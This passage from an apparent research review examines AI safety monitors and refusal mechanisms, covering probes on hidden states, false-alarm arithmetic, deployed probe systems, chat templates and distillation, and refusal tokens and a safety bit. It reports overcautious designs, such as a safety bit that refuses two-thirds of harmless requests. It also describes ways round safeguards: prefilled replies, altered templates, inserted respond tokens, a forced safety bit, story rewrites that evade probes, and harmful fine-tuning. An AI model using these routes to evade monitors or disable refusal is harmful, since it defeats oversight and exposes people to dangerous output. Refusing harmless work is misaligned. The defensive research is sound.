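|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: AdvBench | 0.4% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| Harmful: JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmful: HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| Harmful: StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 93.6% | 100.0% |
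| Harmless: XSTest | 14.0% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| Harmless: BBH, reasoning problems | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Harmless: MMLU, general knowledge | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: SimpleQA, short factual questions | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Neither check flagged anything on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming test or a set of difficult science questions. In the harmless rows, the figures for the two checks evidently leave out the model's own refusals, because adding the probe couldn't otherwise reduce the rate on XSTest from 14.0 to 0.4 percent.

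On the other open-weight models, the probe stayed close to 100 percent with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. All the prefills came from a GPT model the team had fine-tuned to give harmful answers, so they cover a narrow range of harmful writing.

The prefill test addresses the main weakness of template probes, because the model would almost always have continued the harmful answer. But inserting a header can revive the tendency to refuse, so the probe might still be detecting that tendency. In a DeepSeek reasoning model, however, the probe stayed near 100 percent even though the lookahead produced fewer refusals. In that model, at least, the probe seems to detect harm even when the model wouldn't refuse.

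After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning Gemma on ordinary instructions, the probe still caught more than 99 percent of 100-token prefills. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it caught about 90 percent. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with almost 500 for a guard model reading a 10,000-token reply. Some harmful text can still reach the user between checks.

### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate means

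Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If a fraction $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the monitor catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. For every million requests:

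| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless requests | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine, so if the monitor blocked every request that raised an alarm, it would block 111 harmless requests for each harmful one.

The result is worse if the monitor mainly catches requests the model already refuses. Suppose the model would refuse 90 of the 100 harmful requests and answer 10. At the rates Karne measured for Latent Guard on indirect requests, the monitor would catch about 62 of the 100, but only two or three of the 10 that the model would answer. It would therefore raise 9,999 false alarms while adding very little safety.

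Repeated checks add more false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the rate over $n$ independent checks as

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If checks are independent, a 5 percent chance of flagging a harmless reply at each check becomes 40 percent after ten checks. Reading a 500-token reply every 25 tokens means 20 checks, which would turn a 1 percent chance into 18 percent. Checks on the same reply usually aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower. The harmless rows for *Any-Depth Alignment* already include this effect because a reply counts as flagged if any check flags it.

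A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, since it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Gao used a probe to monitor an AI agent for signs that it would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions.

Verifying a low false-alarm rate also takes many harmless examples. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no more than $f$, a developer needs at least $\log 0.05 / \log(1-f)$ independent examples, even if none of them sets off an alarm. That is 299 examples for a rate of 1 percent and 29,956 for 0.01 percent.

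### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described probes, built for their own products, that read many tokens instead of one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the hidden states from all layers at every token while the model writes. If the probe's score gets too high, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

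Averaging a probe's scores over neighbouring tokens prevents one odd token from setting off an alarm. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged over 16 tokens. A single token scoring 8 among 15 zeros then averages 0.5, while 16 tokens scoring 3 each average 3. The live system uses a moving average, which needs less memory.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so the harmless opening of an answer that later turns dangerous is also labeled "harmful". The team therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could score such openings as harmless without much penalty. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, smoothing and weighting together worked better than either alone. This suggests that a monitor can work well on ordinary reply tokens if it combines enough of them, although *Any-Depth Alignment* found single ones unreliable.

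In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent, or 500 per million. If 90 of those 500 alarms were genuine at the base rate in the example above, 18 percent of alarms would be correct, far better than with the single-stage monitor. In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying to break the full system, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. They didn't attack the probe on its own, so this result applies only to the full system.

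Google's probes look for requests that would help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read every token of the prompt at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and don't monitor the reply. Some of their test prompts contained around a million tokens of code with a harmful request placed among them, so the way the probe combined tokens mattered a great deal:

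| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful request. If 10 harmful tokens score 5 and 990 harmless ones score −1, the overall average is −0.94, but the highest 10-token average is 5. Using the highest 10-token average worked well on both measures, and Kramár and colleagues chose this method for further tests. It still missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. They got a lower overall error by sending the uncertain cases, about 8 percent of prompts, to a language model.

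These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but the figures come from test sets, not live traffic. Neither company reports comparing its probes with one that reads only template tokens, so their preference for reading more tokens isn't evidence that the template is a worse place to monitor.

Changing a probe's position in a live service also takes some engineering, because the server processes tokens from many users' requests together. *Undercurrent* (2026) is a tool that matches each hidden state to the right request and token. Operators can probe a single token or a continuous range of the reply, and decide whether the probe may stop generation or only record a score. They have to supply their own trained probe.

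## Designing templates and safety tokens

Monitors don't change a model's reliance on fixed tokens. A developer who can still change the model could make refusal depend on more of the prompt and reply, so that losing a few tokens matters less, or could create a dedicated token or variable for refusal and protect it.

Spreading the refusal decision across many tokens makes it harder for an attacker, a formatting mistake or later fine-tuning to disable refusal at a single point. The case for a dedicated control is that many models already depend heavily on a few tokens, and developers can read, adjust and protect a control when they know where it is. But anyone who gains access to that control can switch refusal off. Registers and gated attention change where attention goes, but experiments on them provide little evidence about refusal, so the useful evidence comes from templates and safety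 tokens.

### Changing the template between training and use

Developers usually fine-tune a model with the template they will use in deployment, because a mismatch can hurt performance. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that this habit can damage safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless maths problems, with or without a system message telling it to be safe, and then tested it both ways. Each cell gives the share of 400 harmful requests that drew the most harmful rating from a GPT-4 judge, followed by accuracy in maths:

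| Fine-tuning format | Tested without safety message | Tested with safety message |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% / 20.3% | 0.0% / 6.5% |
| Without safety message | 11.0% / 33.4% | 1.1% / 30.0% |
| With safety message | 6.8% / 31.6% | 18.1% / 33.5% |

Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model without the safety message and adding the message when the model is in use. On average, 14.5 percent of answers were harmful when the prompt format in use matched the one in fine-tuning, compared with 4.0 percent when the formats differed. Maths accuracy differed by less than three points.

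That message comes before the request, so this comparison doesn't test the template region. Another of their comparisons comes closer because it varies the markers around the user's instruction. Fine-tuning without the markers raised the rate of harmful answers from 11.8 to 40.1 percent when the model was tested without them, but only from 2.8 to 7.8 percent when it was tested with them. The reverse didn't protect the model, since fine-tuning with the markers raised the rate in tests without them from 11.8 to 34.1 percent.

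### Distillation with and without the chat template

In distillation, a small student model learns to match the word probabilities of a larger teacher. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* tested whether the template matters there too. The researchers trained three safety-tuned students on harmless instructions, using either the chat template or plain text with the headings "Instruction" and "Response". The table shows the share of harmful requests from SORRY-Bench that each student answered, first in the chat template and then in plain text:

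| Student | Before distillation | Distilled in plain text | Distilled in chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% / 35.2% | 27.4% / 50.6% | 30.9% / 54.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% / 19.9% | 19.2% / 41.0% | 51.4% / 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% / 44.9% | 34.9% / 57.7% | 41.0% / 54.1% |

When tested in the chat template, students distilled in plain text stayed close to their original safety, while Gemma distilled in the chat template did much worse. But plain-text distillation made all three students less safe when tested in plain text, which a developer who tested only the chat template would have missed.

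On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, chat distillation raised the rate in the chat template from 12.2 to 39.8 percent in Llama and from 17.7 to 30.8 percent in Qwen. Plain-text distillation left Qwen's rate unchanged but raised Llama's to 29.8 percent. The 29.8 percent figure is doubtful because Llama's rate was about 12.5 percent after plain-text distillation with two other training objectives.

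The internal measurements are consistent with the chat-template results. The students' refusal directions had cosine similarities with the originals of 0.97 to 0.99 after plain-text distillation and 0.53 to 0.75 after chat distillation.

Plain-text training may have preserved safety partly because it had little effect on how the students answered in the chat format. Their answers to ordinary instructions in that format improved only 16 to 53 percent as much as after chat distillation. Training on an equal mix of the two formats gave Gemma most of the improvement in ordinary answers, but its rate on SORRY-Bench still rose to 38.9 percent.

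The researchers also gave the teacher and student different templates. When either the teacher or the student alone used the chat template, both Llama and Gemma stayed within about 2.5 points of their original safety. The large losses appeared when both used it. The researchers conclude that the student's template matters most, but these results suggest that whether the two templates match matters more.

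They advise distilling in plain text and deploying with the chat template, but note that nobody has verified this beyond their setting. The advice is reasonable for a service that always applies the chat template. It is riskier for a model with public weights, since users can run it in the format where the damage appears.

The same study removed parts of the template at test time. These are the HarmBench results for the students before distillation:

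| Prompt | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| Without start and end-of-turn tokens | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| Without role tags | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Request alone | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

Llama became less safe as more of the template was removed, while Gemma changed little. Qwen was less safe with a damaged template than with none, so a small formatting bug could reduce safety more than leaving the template out. After chat distillation, Llama instead answered more of the requests with the full template (39.8 percent) than without either group of tokens (about 25 percent). Distillation may have tied compliance to the complete format, though incoherent replies could also have lowered the second figure.

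### Refusal and warning tokens

A dedicated token makes this kind of dependence explicit. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with a "refuse" or "respond" token. The service can then set a threshold $T$ and insert the refuse token whenever

$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) > T$$

If the model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.3, it refuses at a threshold of 0.1 and answers at 0.5. The developer can change the refusal rate by adjusting the threshold, without retraining.

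The test set contained 1,000 requests the model should decline, including unanswerable questions as well as dangerous ones, and 379 similar requests it should answer. When the training data included harmless lookalikes, which resemble requests the model should decline, adding the tokens reduced wrong refusals from 18.2 to 13.3 percent. Without the lookalikes, adding the tokens raised wrong refusals slightly, from 31.8 to 32.9 percent. Kim and Kim had found that even a neutral fixed opening can increase false refusals, so the lookalikes may stop a refuse token from becoming the same kind of shortcut.

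Separate tokens for different kinds of refusal gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for two of five kinds raised correct refusals of those kinds by 5 and 8 points and barely changed wrong refusals. With a single refuse token, the same threshold raised wrong refusals to 22.8 percent.

The reply doesn't always match the token. A judge counted 29 of 1,048 replies after a refuse token as answers, and 46 of 323 replies after a respond token as refusals. Jain and colleagues also warn that a user who can insert the respond token could bypass a refusal, so a service shouldn't give users access to it.

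A token at the start of a reply also can't reflect harm that appears later. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (2025), Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues trained three small models to produce a warning token at any point in a harmful reply. The rest of the training kept the models' other predictions close to the original ones, so they didn't have to learn new refusals. The service flags a reply if the warning token's probability passes 0.1 or 1 percent, depending on the model.

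On 159 harmful requests, the models refused or triggered a flag almost every time, even when the attacker prefilled the reply or sampled it repeatedly. A version trained to produce the token only at the start did about as well on these attacks.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained one safety token at a fixed position and another at varying positions, and stored each defence as a separate set of weight changes. After an attack that fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on about 100 harmful examples, they added each set back to the model. The token trained at varying positions then separated harmful from harmless requests much better than the one trained at a fixed position. This is the most direct evidence that spreading a safety signal over positions makes it more durable, although it comes from one small model.

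The warning token can still share a weakness with ordinary refusal. Removing the refusal direction defeated the defence in Mistral and Phi-3.5, though it didn't stop the warnings in Llama.

### An explicit safety bit

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, put the control inside the network instead of in the text. Halfway through Llama-3.2-1B, they inserted a module that reads the whole prompt and computes a safety score $z$ at each position. The safety bit is

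$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means "help" and 0 means "refuse". The module takes $z$ from the end-of-turn token or averages it over the prompt, and the upper layers receive the bit through attention. Other bits in the module mainly affected wording and style.

The researchers first froze the original model and trained the module to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. For the second stage of training, they paired each of 9,000 harmless prompts with a helpful reply and a refusal, setting the bit to 1 for one reply and 0 for the other. Because both replies had the same prompt, the upper layers had to use the bit to determine which one to produce.

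The table shows the results on XSTest:

| Setting | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit from the end-of-turn token | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Bit from the average over the prompt | 32.4% | 99.5% |
| Bit forced to 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit forced to 0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The override works, but the automatic setting refuses two-thirds of the harmless requests, including "How can I kill a Python process?" The upper layers follow the bit, so a classifier error makes the whole model respond wrongly. The end-of-turn token did no better than the average, probably because the module has no causal mask and was trained with the same label at every position.

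Across three sets of harmful questions, the average attack success rate fell from 24.1 to about 2.2 percent. But with an added suffix, attacks on one set succeeded 18.6 to 20.4 percent of the time, compared with 5.8 percent for a model given only ordinary fine-tuning on helpful replies. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 36.1 to 24.0 percent.

Forcing the bit to 1 removes the added protection but leaves most of the original model's refusals as a fallback, which is useful in a design with a single switch. Feng and colleagues say a deployed version would need access controls on the bit. They tested only this 1-billion-parameter model, so the drawbacks could be different in a larger one.

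### Adjusting the input embeddings

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, leave the model's weights and the text of the prompt unchanged and adjust the prompt's input embeddings. Their method generates a reply, gets a harmfulness score from OpenAI's moderation service, and tests how small random changes to the embeddings affect that score. With $X$ for the embeddings, $h(X)$ for the score of the resulting reply and $U_i$ for random noise, it estimates the slope as

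$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{h(X+\mu U_i)-h(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

and moves the embeddings a short distance in the opposite direction. If raising one number by 0.1 lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6, the slope is −2, so the method raises that number.

On 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, the number of flagged replies fell from 218 to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and also reached zero in three other models. In Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 278 to 59. The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the same service guides the changes and scores the result, and the method stops only when the score drops below 0.1 or the steps run out. A separate judge would give a fairer measure.

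The adjusted embeddings still decoded to the original tokens, so the same text can enter the network as slightly different vectors and get a different reply. This control depends on the moderation service rather than on one token, so it leaves a harmful reply unchanged if the service gives it a low score. Optimising a prompt took 12 to 28 seconds on average in the larger benchmark, which is slow for a chat service.

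### Who controls the template

A hosted service writes the template itself and can strip special tokens from users' messages, hide the probability of a warning token and restrict access to a safety bit. It still has to guard other routes of attack, such as features that let customers prefill replies or fine-tune the model. Filtering special tokens also doesn't stop ordinary text that imitates another speaker's turn.

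Someone running an open-weight model can use any template, block a refuse token or set a safety bit to 1. A dedicated control therefore offers little protection against a determined user, and Xhonneux and colleagues say their method isn't meant for open-weight use. Spreading refusal beyond a single control may make it harder to remove, but users can still fine-tune the model.

Changing the template can greatly increase how often a model gives harmful answers, even if no one has tampered with its weights. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an unmodified Gemma-2-9B on 700 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 2.4 percent of them in its own template, 6.7 percent in a minimal template and 49.9 percent in a template the researchers wrote for a simulated attacker.

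Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples and repaired it with five methods, using its own template. The repaired models answered 2.4 to 30.9 percent of harmful requests in that template and 19.7 to 42.3 percent in the minimal one. From this, Guo and colleagues conclude that the repairs depend on the prompt. But the original Llama already answered 1.7 percent in its own template and 18.6 percent in the minimal one, so nearly all of the weakness left after the best repair (19.7 percent) existed before the harmful fine-tuning.

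Developers should therefore report the format in which they measured a safety result. A hosted service can reasonably limit its claim to the templates it enforces, but a company that releases weights should also report the worst result among the formats people are likely to use.

A hosted model can combine a dedicated control with training that spreads refusal, because the service can protect the control and the training provides a fallback if that protection fails. For open-weight models, spreading refusal is the better choice because users can always change the control.

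### Tests a designer can run

Each test needs both harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test of harmful requests alone. The safety bit's 99.5 percent refusal rate on harmful requests would look excellent without its refusal rate on harmless ones.

| Test | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Formats | Every supported template, with and without a system message, and plain text | Harmful requests answered, harmless ones refused |
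| Missing tokens | Each template token in turn, then whole groups such as the role tags | The same, plus whether replies make sense |
| Later training | Fine-tuning on harmless data in each format, followed by tests in all of them | The same, plus performance on the new task |
| Dedicated control | The token or bit forced each way | How much refusal remains without it |

The first test should include small differences in formatting. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model refused and gave harmful answers at different rates depending on which of two forms of the opening "Okay" was used.

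A simple summary is the gap between the worst format and the standard one:

$$G = \max_f H_f - H_{\text{standard}}$$

where $H_f$ is the share of harmful requests the model answers in format $f$. For Gemma in the distillation study, the gap between plain text and the chat template was 3.9 points before distillation and 21.8 points after plain-text distillation, although the chat-template score had barely moved. With 400 requests and a true rate of 10 percent, each measurement has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a gap of one or two points may be chance.

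Checking that replies make sense matters because a judge can count nonsense as safe. In the distillation study, removing the refusal direction from the chat-distilled Llama reduced harmful answers from 35 to 20 percent, but 9 of the 40 replies became repetitive or off-topic.

The fine-tuning test should include harmful requests that resemble the new task. Lyu and colleagues added refusal examples to their maths training data, which almost eliminated harmful answers to requests like those in the examples. The fine-tuned model still often answered harmful requests combined with a maths problem, which the original model had nearly always refused. Using a different template after fine-tuning greatly reduced those answers.
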